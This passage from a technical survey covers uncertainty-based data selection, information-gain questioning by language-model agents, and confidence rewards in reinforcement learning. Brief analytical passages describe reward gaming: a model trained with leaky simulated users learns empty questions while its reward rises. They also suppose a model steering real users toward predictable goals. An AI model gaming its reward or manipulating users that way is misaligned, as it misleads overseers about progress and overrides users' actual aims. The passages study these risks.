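The formula comes from looking for the example that would most raise the probability of the correct held-out answers if the model trained on it. Measuring this directly would require a trial update for every candidate. Bayes' rule avoids those updates, because learning an example's answer raises the probability of the held-out answers by the same factor as learning the held-out answers raises the probability of the example's answer. Expected information gain has the same symmetry, but here the answers are known, so the score estimates the truth gain on the held-out data.

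An exact calculation would need a second model trained on both the held-out data and everything the main model has seen so far. Mindermann and colleagues instead trained a small model on the held-out data and never updated it. On handwritten digits, their ranking of examples had a correlation of only 0.51 with a near-exact ranking.

The rough version still matched random selection's best accuracy in 2 epochs instead of 50 on a million clothing photographs from the web, many with wrong labels. Its final accuracy was 72%, compared with 70% for random selection. But it doesn't fully solve the problem of duplicates, because several copies of an unlearned example can all score highly in the same batch.

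Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Holdout-Loss-Based Data Selection for LLM Finetuning via In-Context Learning*, adapted the score to larger language models and removed the second model. They put three similar held-out examples in the prompt and measured how much the loss on the training answer fell. They gave more weight in training to examples whose loss fell more.

They tested four Llama and Qwen models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. GPT-4o judged which model's response was closer to a reference answer and chose the reweighted model over the ordinarily fine-tuned one in 71% to 85% of comparisons. The range was 61% to 94% for training on preference pairs. The new method won about half the time against the original method, which uses a separate model.

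These win rates probably overstate what the score contributes. The held-out examples came from a cleaner source or from the target subject, and ordinary training did not use them. Some of the gain may therefore come from having examples that resemble the test. *Train on Validation (ToV)* (2025) supports this reading. With 8,192 selected examples, its method beat both random and maximum-uncertainty selection, and a good selection method could be worth as much as doubling the data. But the improvement was small when the training pool and the validation set came from the same dataset.

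The same subtraction works on single tokens. *ssToken* (2025) describes an earlier method, RHO-1, that ranks each token by its "excess loss" relative to a model trained on high-quality data. *What Should SFT Learn?* (2026) instead measures how much the task description helps predict each token, which requires no second model. If a token has a probability of 1/8 without the task and 1/2 with it, its surprise falls from 3 bits to 1, a drop of two thirds. Weighting tokens this way consistently beat standard fine-tuning.

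### Allowing for what the other examples teach

To avoid duplicates, a rule has to score each example in light of those already chosen. Deb, Thekumparampil and colleagues (2025), in *FisherSFT*, do this with Fisher information, which measures how precisely a set of data determines a model's parameters. They treat the language model's last layer as the only part to be learned. Each token then has an embedding x, the list of numbers that the last layer receives, and a matrix V adds up what the chosen examples cover. For an example with one token, the score is

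gain = log₂ det(V + xxᵀ) − log₂ det(V)

The determinant (det) grows most when the new embedding points in a direction that V doesn't yet cover. In the table's example, each embedding has two numbers, the first for film and the second for cooking. V starts as the identity matrix.

| Candidate | Embedding | Gain if chosen first | Gain after a film example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film example | (2, 0) | 2.32 | 0.85 for an exact copy |
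| Cooking example | (0, 1) | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The film example scores higher at first, but once it is in the set, a copy of it scores lower than the cooking example.

To make the calculation feasible, Deb and colleagues replaced the Fisher information with a lower bound that leaves out the model's predicted probabilities. Their score therefore depends only on the embeddings. It rewards variety but can't detect wrong answers. Two tokens with matching embeddings get the same score, even if the model predicts one with 99% confidence and can't predict the other at all.

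They selected between 100 and 5,000 of 10,000 Shakespeare sentences and fine-tuned GPT-2 on them. GPT-4o preferred this model's text to text from a model trained on random sentences in 56% to 80% of comparisons, and to text from a model trained on sentences chosen by another diversity method in 54% to 84%. Each figure comes from 100 prompts, so the lowest ones could be due to chance. GPT-2 is also very small and old.

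Pandia and colleagues tested variety in a simpler way, grouping the training examples into clusters by their embeddings and picking one at random from each. On the multiple-choice datasets, this did about as well as random selection, which already covers a narrow dataset well. On the more varied Tülu 3 sample, it beat random selection on some tests. With 5% of the data, it scored 62.6% on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, against 61.2% for random selection and 62.2% for the full sample. On the programming benchmark, it did worse than random selection with 5% of the data (31.8% against 36.5%) but better with 25% (40.2% against 37.5%).

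Across the multiple-choice experiments, accuracy was lower when the selected examples were spread less evenly over the full dataset's clusters, with rank correlations between −0.71 and −0.90. Picking the highest-perplexity example in each cluster instead of a random one didn't help. These results are decent evidence that selecting by difficulty fails because the resulting set is too narrow, though Pandia and colleagues say they haven't shown causation.

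Training on examples chosen by a selection score and beating the full dataset is weaker evidence that the score works than beating a random subset. In *What Makes Good Instruction-Tuning Data?* (2026), a model fine-tuned on a chosen 10% of one dataset had a winning score 21.5% higher than one fine-tuned on all of it. The method favours examples that make other tasks easier when they appear in the prompt. But the other selection methods in the study also beat the full data on nearly every test, so much of the benefit may come from leaving out redundant and noisy examples.

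### Choosing data for one prompt

All these methods choose a single training set to use for all future prompts. In *Efficiently Learning at Test-Time*, Hübotter, Bongni and colleagues (2024) instead fine-tune the model briefly for each prompt before it responds. Their selection method, SIFT, picks the texts that should most reduce uncertainty about the response to that prompt. Like the EPIG rule for choosing what to label, SIFT measures uncertainty about the predictions of interest rather than about all the model's parameters.

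SIFT measures the similarity of two texts by multiplying their embeddings together. If k is the list of similarities between the prompt and the chosen texts, and K is the table of similarities among the chosen texts, then

uncertainty about the response = similarity of the prompt to itself − kᵀ(K + λI)⁻¹k

Here I is the identity matrix and λ is a constant. A larger λ favours similarity to the prompt over variety.

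Hübotter and colleagues give the example of a prompt asking how old Michael Jordan is and how many children he has. A search for the nearest texts returns his age and then his date of birth, which repeats the information. SIFT returns his age and then the number of his children. Suppose the prompt's embedding lies halfway between "age" and "children", which are unrelated, and λ is 0.01. The uncertainty starts at 1 and falls to 0.505 after a text about his age. Adding a second copy of that text lowers it only to 0.502, while adding a text about his children instead lowers it to 0.010.

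For each prompt, the researchers fine-tuned a 124-million-parameter GPT-2 for one step on each of 50 texts from the Pile, a collection of 210 million training texts, and then measured how well the model predicted new text. With texts chosen by SIFT, the loss was 73.5% of the original model's. It was 78.3% with the nearest texts and 80.2% with the texts the method was most uncertain about among the 200 nearest. Training repeatedly on the single nearest text raised the loss to 133.3%. SIFT's advantage ranged from 31 points on grant applications to none on legal texts and mathematics exercises.

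SIFT's uncertainty estimate also correlated with the model's loss after fine-tuning, at about 0.4, which makes it useful for deciding when to stop. But the formula uses only similarities between texts, so a text that gave the wrong age for Michael Jordan could reduce the measured uncertainty as much as a correct one. SIFT therefore depends on a trustworthy collection to search.

### Problems the model solves about half the time

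In reinforcement learning with checkable answers, developers choose problems instead of worked examples. A common method, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), has the policy attempt each problem several times and compares each attempt with the rest:

advantage = (reward for this attempt − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. If every attempt passes or every attempt fails, all the advantages are zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. For a policy that solves the problem with probability p and makes G attempts,

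chance of no learning signal = p^G + (1 − p)^G

*ThinkPrior* (2026) calculates that the chance of eight attempts all succeeding or all failing is 0.8% for a problem the policy solves half the time and 66% for one it solves 95% of the time. A problem it solves 5% of the time is just as wasteful as one it solves 95% of the time. *Goldilocks RL* (2026) shows that even when the results are mixed, the size of the update is at most a constant times √(p(1 − p)), where p is the success rate. This limit is also highest at a 50% success rate.

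Entropy about whether an attempt will pass is highest at a 50% success rate. High entropy is a better guide here than in a labelled dataset because the randomness comes from the policy's own sampling, which training can change. A wrong answer key also does less harm, because a policy that reliably finds the true answer fails the faulty check every time, so the rule skips that problem. True-or-false questions are an exception, since a policy that guesses will pass half the time.

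Koyluoglu (2026), in *Thompson-Sampled Curriculum for GRPO*, tested this rule unusually carefully. The 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model got all eight attempts right or all eight wrong on 51.4% of 37,970 mathematics problems. Koyluoglu sorted the problems into nine bins by the number of correct attempts and kept an estimate of how much the rewards varied in each bin. To choose each problem, the method drew a plausible value of this variation for every bin and took a problem from the bin with the highest draw. It therefore favoured bins with mixed results but sometimes returned to bins whose estimates were uncertain.

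The table compares selection rules when each update used eight problems with eight attempts each. The untrained model's accuracy was 37.5%.

| How the problems were chosen | Accuracy after 250 updates | Attempts generated per update |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 40.2% | 64 |
| At random, after removing problems with 0 or 8 correct attempts | 41.2% | 64 |
| Fixed weights for each bin | 41.6% | 64 |
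| Continually updated estimates for each bin | 42.3% | 64 |
| At random, discarding problems with no signal after the attempts (DAPO) | 42.5% | 137 |

This comparison somewhat overstates the method's advantage. Random selection reached 41.6% when it divided the same 64 attempts among four problems instead of eight, which cuts the lead from two points to 0.6. With the learning rate tuned separately for each method, Koyluoglu's method was ahead in seven of ten ways of dividing up the attempts, and its average lead over all ten was 0.64 points. It was ahead in all four that used the largest budget, 128 attempts per update.

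The reason for the gain is less clear than the theory suggests. The share of wasted problems that the method removed did not correlate with the improvement in accuracy. The improvement did correlate with the variety of difficulty within each update (0.88), which resembles Pandia and colleagues' result. But when Koyluoglu increased this variety directly, accuracy rose much less than the correlation predicted.

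The extra accuracy came from more reliable answers. Averaged over the ten settings, the model trained with this method solved 15.1% of test problems on all 16 attempts, compared with 14.2% for random selection. It solved 75.0% at least once, compared with 75.5%. The method therefore made the model more consistent on problems it could already sometimes solve, while moving it towards answers that a checker had confirmed.

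Sun, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models with Intrinsic Exploration*, choose prompts without measuring success rates. They start with prompts that have low perplexity under the model and gradually move to those with higher perplexity. They also give more weight to responses with above-average entropy. With Qwen3-4B, this method averaged 76.0% on four mathematics benchmarks using 348,000 attempts, while selecting a random fifth of each batch gave 71.3% using 553,000. With Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the scores were almost equal, 39.6% and 39.5%, but the method used 40% fewer attempts.

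It is doubtful that choosing prompts by perplexity produced these gains. Perplexity correlated only weakly with success rate, between −0.17 and −0.23. Without the entropy weights or extra attempts, Qwen2.5-Math-7B averaged 36.8%, less than with random selection, though random selection used more attempts. For Qwen2.5-7B, the reported scores for the perplexity schedule alone are identical to those for random selection on all four benchmarks, which looks like a reporting error.

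### Does the saving survive the cost of scoring?

A rule that halves the training data saves no compute if scoring the data takes as much compute as training on it. Only some researchers include scoring in their compute totals.

| Study | Cost of scoring | Included in the main result? |
|---|---|---|
| Mindermann and colleagues | A second model, plus a pass over ten candidates for each one used | Not in the count of epochs |
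| Zhang and colleagues | About 1.5% extra training time, or 10% with a second model | Reported separately |
| Pandia and colleagues | One pass over the data for perplexity or clustering; one or two full training runs for the other difficulty scores | Reported separately |
| Hübotter and colleagues | Less than 5% more than a nearest-text search, with 1,000 candidates | Reported separately |
| Koyluoglu | 303,760 attempts to sort the problems into bins | No |
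| Sun and colleagues | Negligible next to generating responses | Not in the count of attempts |

*No Train No Gain* (2023) separates the overhead of reducible holdout loss into training the second model, storing its losses and scoring candidates during training. Developers can reuse the second model and its stored losses across many runs, but they have to score candidates in every run. Scoring an example takes about a third of the computation of training on it, so scoring ten to use one makes each update take about 4.3 times as much computation. On the clothing photographs, the method needed so many fewer updates that it still used 2.7 times less computation overall, including the second model. On a sentiment task, it only halved the number of epochs, from 6 to 3, so it would have used about twice as much computation as random selection.

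Koyluoglu used 303,760 attempts to sort the problems, more than nine times the 32,000 in the largest standard training run. That was reasonable for a study that reused the bins over many runs, but a developer who trains once would use far more attempts for sorting than for training. Using those attempts to train longer on random problems might not have helped much. When Koyluoglu extended two settings to 1,000 updates, random selection still trailed by more than a point in both.

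## Can a model learn to ask users the questions that reduce its uncertainty?

A model can learn to ask questions that reduce its uncertainty, at least when another program plays the user. The model is uncertain about what the user wants, and the user's reply is the feedback, so the model can pick questions by expected information gain, just as a developer picks comparisons for a rater. In games and simulated tasks, this works much better than letting the model choose questions without this criterion. It is less clear that the rewards used in training teach models to understand users, because some are given whenever the user's reply changes what the model does next.

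### Eight possible goals

Suppose a user is thinking of one of eight animals, all equally likely as far as the model knows, so the model's uncertainty is 3 bits. If four of the animals live in water, asking whether the animal lives in water leaves four candidates whatever the answer, which reduces the uncertainty by 1 bit.

The model could instead ask, "Is it a penguin?" A yes would remove all 3 bits, but the chance of a yes is one in eight. A no would leave seven animals and remove 0.19 bits. The expected gain is therefore 1/8 × 3 + 7/8 × 0.19 = 0.54 bits. Three questions that each halve the remaining animals always identify the right one, while naming animals one at a time takes 4.4 questions on average.

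A language model can follow the same procedure with less tidy goals:

1. List hypotheses about what the user wants that fit the conversation so far.
2. Write several candidate questions.
3. Predict how the user would answer each question under each hypothesis.
4. Ask the question with the highest expected information gain.
5. Add the reply to the conversation, revise the list and repeat.

Kobalczyk, Astorga and colleagues (2025), in *Active Task Disambiguation with LLMs*, used this procedure for games of 20 questions and for writing code, where the hypotheses are programs that all satisfy the request as written. They gave every hypothesis the same probability, because the model's preferences may not match the user's, and assumed that users answer truthfully. Under these two assumptions, the best yes-or-no question is the one that splits the hypotheses most evenly. Choosing questions this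 way worked better than asking the model directly for a good question.

A question that splits the possibilities evenly isn't always the best one if users sometimes answer incorrectly. Suppose people get the water question wrong 20% of the time, perhaps because they are unsure about crocodiles. The question then yields only 0.28 bits of information, about half as much as asking about the penguin.

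### Searching for a question during the conversation

*BED-LLM* (Choudhury, Williamson and colleagues, 2025) dropped the assumption that answers are reliable and focused much more on the first step, listing the hypotheses. Language models are bad at this step. When the researchers asked a model 200 times to name a famous person who fitted the conversation so far, a few names, such as Vincent van Gogh, made up most of the answers. In another game, GPT-4o-mini had learned that the person was male but still listed Angela Davis and Rosa Parks.

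BED-LLM therefore builds the model's beliefs externally, as a list of candidates. It asks the model for a varied list, aiming for at least 15 candidates in the 20-questions games. For each candidate, it has the model estimate how probable each past answer would be if that candidate were the right one, and it drops the candidate if any of these probabilities is below 20%. It keeps candidates from the previous turn if they fit the latest answer, and it gives all remaining candidates equal weight.

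The model next writes 15 questions, and BED-LLM scores each one with the BALD formula for expected information gain, using possible goals in place of possible reward models. Choudhury and colleagues give an example from a game in which the model tries to identify a famous man. The answer to "Is this person European?" has an entropy of 0.97 bits, of which 0.17 would remain if the model knew who the man was, so the gain is 0.80 bits. The answer to whether he prefers thrash metal to death metal has almost as much entropy, 0.89 bits, but 0.88 would remain even if the model knew who he was, so the gain is 0.01 bits.

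They tested six models on 100 animals, 100 celebrities and 100 miscellaneous things. The model asking the questions never saw these lists, and another copy of the same model answered them. The table averages the success rates after 20 questions over all 18 combinations of model and category.

| How the model chose questions | Average success |
|---|---|
| Direct prompting for the next question | 30.3% |
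| Reasoning about what to ask, then asking | 39.5% |
| Picking the best of BED-LLM's candidate questions by its own judgement | 38.6% |
| Choosing the most even split | 55.4% |
| BED-LLM | 70.7% |
| BED-LLM, scoring by answer entropy alone | 57.6% |
| BED-LLM, without checking hypotheses against past answers | 26.8% |

The lead over direct prompting is 40 points in this table, and Choudhury and colleagues report an overall average of 37.4. In the last row, where the hypotheses weren't checked against the conversation, the full information-gain formula did slightly worse than no formula, so this check mattered more than the exact way of scoring questions.

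BED-LLM's advantage persisted when a different model gave the answers, which imitates a real user better. In a vaguer task, the model asked a simulated user five multiple-choice questions about their taste in films and then recommended ten. BED-LLM's recommendations got higher ratings than those from direct prompting, though the lead was smaller than in 20 questions. Scoring questions by answer entropy alone gave no improvement on this task. Piriyakulkij, Acquaviva and colleagues (2026), in *Induction and Inquiry via Probabilistic Reasoning over Language and Code*, similarly found that a shopping assistant with a fixed list of products was more likely to discover a customer's preferred product if it chose questions by information gain.

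BED-LLM can still become certain of the wrong goal. If a user misspeaks, or the model misjudges how someone with the true goal would answer, the check removes the true goal. The check covers the whole conversation, so the true goal fails again whenever the model suggests it. Further questions then narrow the list to a wrong candidate, and the measured uncertainty falls to zero just as it would if the model were right.

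The search also makes the games slower. With a 72-billion-parameter model, 100 games about animals took two and a half hours with BED-LLM and 26 minutes with direct prompting.

### Rewarding replies that change the next action

Training can do this work before the conversation, so that the model asks a good question when it needs one. Choosing what to reward is difficult because a reward for finishing the task comes only at the end and doesn't show which questions helped.

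*InfoPO* (Kong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) rewards each turn by how much the reply to it changes what the model does next. It compares the probability of the action the model took after the original reply with the probability of that same action when the reply is replaced by "No information found."

reward for a turn = average, over the tokens of the next action, of log P(token with the reply shown) − log P(token with the reply hidden)

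Suppose an agent asks which airport the user wants to fly from and then searches for flights from Gatwick. The word "Gatwick" is very likely given the user's reply but unlikely without it, so the question earns a reward. Calculating this reward requires no extra conversations, but it made training take about 1.6 times as long.

Kong and colleagues add this reward to the usual task reward and train with GRPO, using five attempts at each task. The task reward provides no training signal when all five attempts get the same result, as with mathematics problems that a model always fails. Early in training, this happened in 31% to 42% of the groups of five on two of the benchmarks and in 76% to 81% on the third, which has long customer-service conversations. The information reward still differs between attempts in these groups, and a gate gives it more weight there.

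The method raised the average score of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model across 13 measures from 0.267 to 0.455, while the best of three other reinforcement-learning methods reached 0.410. The smaller Qwen3-4B improved from 0.326 to 0.481, compared with 0.416 for the best alternative. On a benchmark where the agent has to find out what a program should do before writing it, the Qwen2.5 model solved 42.6% of tasks with this method and 35.2% with the best alternative. On another benchmark, the turns with high information rewards moved to the start of the conversation during training, so the models seem to have learned to clarify before acting.

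### Is a reply that changes the model's mind a reply that corrects it?

Rewarding a reply for influencing the agent's next action differs from rewarding it for moving the agent toward the truth. Suppose a user with two bookings asks an agent to cancel "my flight", and the agent gives each booking a 50% chance. It asks which flight the user means. The user says, "The one to see my mother", and the agent, now 95% sure that this is the flight to Lisbon, cancels it. The table compares the reply's influence with its truth gain, which is the change in the log-probability of the correct booking.

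| | Influence on the action | Truth gain |
|---|---|---|
| The user meant Lisbon | +0.93 bits | +0.93 bits |
| The user meant the other flight | +0.93 bits | −3.32 bits |

The influence is the same in both cases because its formula doesn't include the user's goal.

Kong and colleagues prove that an agent can't succeed unless the user's replies influence it. To identify one of eight equally likely goals 90% of the time, the agent needs at least 2.25 bits of influence in total from the replies. But influence doesn't guarantee success. An agent that misread every reply in a consistent way, always taking one goal for another, would receive the full 3 bits and never succeed.

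Their theory and their method also compare the reply with different things. The proof compares what the agent does after the reply with its average behavior over all the replies it might receive, so a perfectly predictable reply gets no credit. Training instead compares it with what the agent would do after the sentence "No information found." Suppose an agent asks "Shall I go ahead?", the user always says "Sure", and the agent proceeds with a probability of 90% after "Sure" but 20% after "No information found." The reply carries no information, yet it has an influence of 2.2 bits. Kong and colleagues tried three other placeholders, including random tokens, and the average reward changed by less than 7%. The wording of the placeholder therefore matters little, but any fixed placeholder would give "Sure" too much credit.

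The main safeguard is the task reward. Without it, the Qwen3-4B model ended with an average score of 0.319, slightly worse than before training. Giving the information reward too much weight also reduced performance. The gate is meant to balance the two rewards, and models without it asked far more open-ended questions. With the gate, 58.8% of the turns in the top tenth for information reward were targeted questions about details the task required, and 12.4% were generic questions.

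However, this safeguard is missing when all five attempts at a task fail, which is when the agent most needs it. The task reward then can't favour one attempt over another, so the information reward alone determines which behaviour is reinforced. The gate also gives the information reward the most weight in this case, which was typical early in training on the customer-service benchmark.

Kong and colleagues checked whether the information reward went to sensible actions on this benchmark. "Good" actions received an average reward of 0.380, and "meaningless" ones 0.017. But a tool call counted as good if it ran, was used properly and didn't repeat an earlier one, so cancelling the wrong flight could count as good. The check shows that meaningless actions receive little reward on average, but it doesn't show that the agent understood the replies correctly.

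### Rewarding belief in the true goal

One remedy is to use the truth gain itself as the reward. Deng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain*, trained a separate 1.7-billion-parameter model, the clarifier, to help an agent with vague customer requests. After each of the agent's tool calls, the clarifier can put a question to the user or stay silent. Its reward is

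reward = average log P(token of the true goal, after the question and reply) − average log P(token of the true goal, before them)

The clarifier receives zero reward if it asks nothing and a negative reward if the exchange is confusing, so it has an incentive to ask only when the reply should help. In the flight example, this reward would penalise an exchange that left the model more confident in the wrong booking.

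The researchers trained the clarifier on retail tasks and tested it on 115 other retail tasks and 50 airline tasks. The table gives the results with an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model as the agent, averaged over the two domains.

| Clarifier | Tasks completed | Questions per task |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15.4% | 0 |
| Untrained | 14.9% | 4.2 |
| Trained to please a language-model judge of question quality | 13.2% | 2.9 |
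| Trained on belief in the true goal | 17.8% | 1.3 |
| None, but the agent sees the full request from the start | 18.0% | 0 |

The trained clarifier asked less than a third as many questions as the untrained one, and the agent completed more tasks. Across five agents, the average completion rate rose from 23.6% to 27.3%. That 3.7-point gain weights the 50 airline tasks as heavily as the 115 retail ones. If every task counts equally, the gain is about 2.6 points. The gains are small because vague requests caused few of the failures. Even an agent that knew exactly what the user wanted failed 82% of the time, as the last row of the table shows.

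It is puzzling that success fell to 12.8% when Deng and colleagues rewarded only the "after" term. Their training method compares candidate questions about the same conversation, and these all have the same "before" term, so subtracting it shouldn't change which question wins. The drop must come from how the two versions scored silence, or from chance. Chance is a serious possibility because a single airline task is worth two percentage points.

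This reward also requires a written record of what the user really wanted, which exists in a simulation but rarely for real people. A model trained with real people might also get a higher reward by steering them towards goals that are easy to predict, which it can't do with simulated users because their goals are fixed in advance.

### Simulated users who give too much away

Scoring replies against the truth doesn't help if the simulated user reveals the truth no matter what the model asks. In the eight-animal example, a good yes-or-no question earns 1 bit on average. But if the model asks "Can you tell me more?" and the simulated user answers "I'm thinking of a penguin", that empty question earns 3 bits. Training would then teach the model to ask empty questions, while the rising reward would look like progress.

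Deng and colleagues anticipated this problem and replaced the benchmark's ordinary simulated user with a strict one that reveals a detail only when asked a specific, relevant question about it. This removes the easy reward but may overcorrect. Real people often say what they want when asked an open question, so a model trained with a strict simulator may learn to ask narrow questions when "What did you have in mind?" would be quicker.

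Kong and colleagues tested their trained agents with a stronger simulated user and with a differently prompted one. Scores stayed about the same or improved, by up to four points. This shows that the agents hadn't learned only the quirks of one simulator. But all the simulators were OpenAI models, which may all behave in ways that people don't, such as answering every question fully and patiently.

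### Copying a Bayesian questioner

Another way to avoid a flawed reward is to train the model by imitation, without a reward. In *Learning What to Ask and What to Believe*, Li, Chang and Garcia (2026) wrote a small program that keeps explicit probabilities over the possible answers and always asks the question with the highest expected information gain. They then fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B to imitate it on three tasks: working out hidden logic circuits, recommending a film after ten comparisons, and guessing a secret word from feedback on its letters.

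Some copies of the model learned only the program's questions and final answers. Others also learned to write out the program's beliefs before each step.

| | Before training | Questions and answers only | With beliefs written out | The program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circuit puzzles solved | 0% | 92.0% | 92.7% | 100% |
| Best film recommended | 3.2% | 8.5% | 34.5% | 41.0% |
| Attempts to guess the word | 32.0 | 19.2 | 3.4 | 2.3 |

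On the film task, the models that didn't write out their beliefs asked fairly informative questions but couldn't turn the answers into a good recommendation. When the researchers applied the best possible reasoning to those same conversations, the success rate rose much of the way to the program's level. In the circuit puzzles, the replies are parts of the solution, so writing out beliefs barely helped.

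To test how much the choice of questions mattered, Li and colleagues also trained models on a version of the program that asked questions at random. Models trained on the information-gain version solved 42 percentage points more circuits than these models and recommended the best film 17 points more often. This is cleaner evidence for expected information gain than a comparison with direct prompting, because the puzzles, belief updates and training method were the same. However, each result comes from a single training run.

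The skill didn't carry over to new tasks. Models trained on two of the puzzles did about as well on the third as the untrained model, and in one case worse. Li and colleagues contrast this with earlier work by Qiu and colleagues, who trained models to copy a Bayesian program's predictions and found that the ability transferred to new kinds of recommendation and shopping. Those models didn't have to choose what to ask. On the present evidence, an 8-billion-parameter model that imitates a good questioner learns a procedure for each puzzle rather than a general habit of looking for informative questions.

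The word game also produced false certainty in about 2% of games. The model left the secret word off its written list of candidates, then repeated a single guess until it ran out of turns. The original program never made this mistake, so its games contained no examples of how to recover.

### Questions that inform but annoy

Questions that yield more information can take more work to answer. With eight equally likely goals, a question with four evenly balanced options yields 2 bits, and one that lists all eight goals yields 3, but the user has to read all eight. Kobalczyk and colleagues therefore subtract a penalty for the user's effort from each question's expected information gain. If the penalty is 0.6 bits, the model should ask about water (1 bit) but not about the penguin (0.54 bits).

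A system also has to decide whether to ask anything at all. *CLAIM* (Yang, Zhao and Dou, 2026) cites earlier findings that unnecessary questions interrupt people and worsen their experience. Its method has several language models answer the same request and treats disagreement between them as a sign that information is missing. If a question is needed, the method simulates a reply to each candidate and chooses the question whose reply leaves the models disagreeing least. It then trains a single model on these choices.

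Models also disagree when a request has many good answers, so CLAIM has one model judge whether the request is complete and another resolve any conflict between that judgment and the disagreement signal. But CLAIM scores each question using only one simulated reply, so the score measures realised rather than expected gain. A question can therefore score highest because the simulated user happened to give an unusually specific answer.

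Asking too many questions can also make an agent worse at its task. When Deng and colleagues varied the maximum number of questions, average success rose from about 15% with no questions to more than 21% at an intermediate limit, then levelled off or fell. They suggest that redundant exchanges distract the agent.

Neither they nor Kong and colleagues measured annoyance. They counted turns and steps, so a quick yes-or-no question counted the same as one that required the user to find an order number. Simulated users never lose patience, so setting a realistic penalty for each question would require trials with people who are free to give up.

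## Can a model's own confidence replace human feedback?

A model's own confidence can replace outside feedback for a short time, on problems where the answers it already favours are mostly right. The developer supplies questions, but no rater, answer key or test, and rewards the model for being sure, which is the most literal way to train for lower uncertainty. With longer training, the model usually becomes more certain and less accurate. Nearly all the evidence comes from reasoning problems with checkable answers and from models of up to 8 billion parameters. Whether confidence could replace people who judge tone or helpfulness is largely untested.

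### Ways to score certainty

*How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) collected the confidence rewards that researchers had proposed. (RLVR is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the usual training on checkable answers.) The table shows the main ones. T is the number of tokens in a response, V is the number of tokens in the vocabulary, and pₜ is the model's probability distribution for token t.

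| Reward | Formula | Method |
|---|---|---|
| Token entropy | −(H₁ + H₂ + … + H_T) / T | RENT, EM-RL |
| Self-certainty | Average of log₂(1 / (V × pₜ(v))) over every position t and every vocabulary token v | Intuitor |
| Log-probability per token | (log p₁(y₁) + … + log p_T(y_T)) / T, where yₜ is the token written | EM-RL |
| Sequence probability | p₁(y₁) × p₂(y₂) × … × p_T(y_T) | RLSC |
| Majority vote | 1 if the response's answer is the most common among N samples, otherwise 0 | TTRL |
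| Answer margin | Highest probability minus second highest, averaged over the tokens of the answer | RLSF |

These rewards can differ on which prediction is more certain. Suppose a vocabulary has only four tokens. One prediction gives them 85%, 5%, 5% and 5%, and another gives them 49%, 49%, 1% and 1%. The first has the lower entropy (0.85 bits against 1.14), but the second has the higher self-certainty (1.84 bits against 1.30), because self-certainty depends mainly on how little probability the unlikely tokens get.

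The probability of a response depends heavily on its length. If a model gives each token it writes a 95% probability, a 10-token response has a probability of 60% and a 100-token response 0.6%. Dividing the log probability by length removes this bias but creates another, as the experiments below show.

Majority voting compares only the final answers, so it needs answers that a program can extract and match, such as numbers. It doesn't work for essays or advice.

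### The first reported gains

*Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning* (Prabhudesai, Chen et al., 2025) introduced RENT, which rewards a model for low token entropy. Training Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with RENT on the 30 problems of the AIME 2024 mathematics competition, without the answers, raised its accuracy on those problems from 11.0% to 27.0%. Training with TTRL's majority-vote reward instead raised it to 17.2%.

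They also tested whether the model had only learned to put its answers in the format the grading program requires. A reward for correct formatting alone raised AIME accuracy to 13.9%, so formatting explains little of that gain. It explains more on GSM8K, a set of school math word problems and the only benchmark in the study with separate training and test problems. The formatting reward raised the same model's accuracy there from 78.0% to 91.1%, slightly above RENT's 90.0%. RENT beat the formatting reward for the other four models, in one case by 64.5% to 28.0%.

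Reinforcement learning from self-feedback (RLSF) comes closest to replacing human feedback, because it follows the same procedure as RLHF but takes its comparisons from the model's confidence instead of human raters. In van Niekerk, Vukovic and colleagues (2025), *Post-Training Large Language Models via Reinforcement Learning from Self-Feedback*, the model writes ten solutions to each question, and the method ranks them by how confident the model was in the tokens of the final answer. A reward model then learns from these rankings as it would from a rater's choices. On GSM8K, training against this reward model raised a 7-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model from 53.7% to 58.6%. Picking the most confident of ten solutions, without any training, gave 58.5%. The trained model therefore reached about the same accuracy without having to write ten solutions to every question.

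Van Niekerk and colleagues also tested the reward models on pairs of mathematical solutions that people had already judged. Reward models trained only on confidence picked the preferred solution 76% and 81% of the time, compared with about 97% for two leading reward models trained on preference data. Guessing would give 50%, so confidence carried a good deal of information about which solution was better. Still, the models trained on confidence made roughly six to eight times as many mistakes as the leading models. The models also differed in size and family, so the exact gap is uncertain.

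### Why confidence grows whether or not the model is right

He and colleagues explain both the gains and the later failures by sharpening, which means moving probability towards the answers a model already favours. Their main result concerns majority voting. The training objective is the average reward minus β times the divergence from the current policy, so a larger β means a more cautious update. The best policy under this objective multiplies the probability of every response that reaches the majority answer by e^(1/β), then rescales all the probabilities to add up to 1. If the majority answer had probability p, then

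new p = p·e^(1/β) / (p·e^(1/β) + 1 − p)

With p = 0.6 and β = 1, the probability of the majority answer rises to 0.80, whether or not that answer is correct. If it is correct, its log-probability rises by 0.42 bits. If it is wrong, and the correct answer started with the remaining 40%, the log-probability of the correct answer falls by 1.02 bits.

Each round of training multiplies the odds of the model's favourite answer by e. Under Bayes' rule, a learner should make the same update when an independent rater who is right 73% of the time confirms that answer. The model therefore changes as if such a rater had agreed with it, although no one has checked the answer. Two more rounds raise the probability to 0.92 and then 0.97.

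He and colleagues prove that the probability of the original majority answer converges to 1 and that the remaining gap eventually shrinks by at least a constant factor at each step. They assume that the most common answer never changes during training and that every update moves the policy at least some minimum fraction of the way to the optimum. At each step, their derivation measures divergence from the latest policy. A penalty that always pulled towards the original model would stop the example at 0.80 if the majority stayed the same, but this penalty has to be strong. In their experiments, they tried a weight of β = 0.005, which makes the multiplier e^200 and allows almost complete certainty. Adding that penalty delayed collapse by only about 40 steps.

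They tested the assumptions by training on each of four problems separately, with 1,024 samples per vote. The majority answer to each problem stayed the same, and its probability rose from 7–15% to at least 98.5% within 50 steps. Their ordinary training used only eight samples per vote, so the majority was less stable. If two answers have probabilities of 60% and 40%, the less likely one wins an outright majority of eight samples 17% of the time.

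The proof covers only majority voting. For rewards based on entropy or sequence probability, He and colleagues sketch a similar argument. Self-certainty needs a separate argument, because a more probable response doesn't always earn a higher self-certainty reward.

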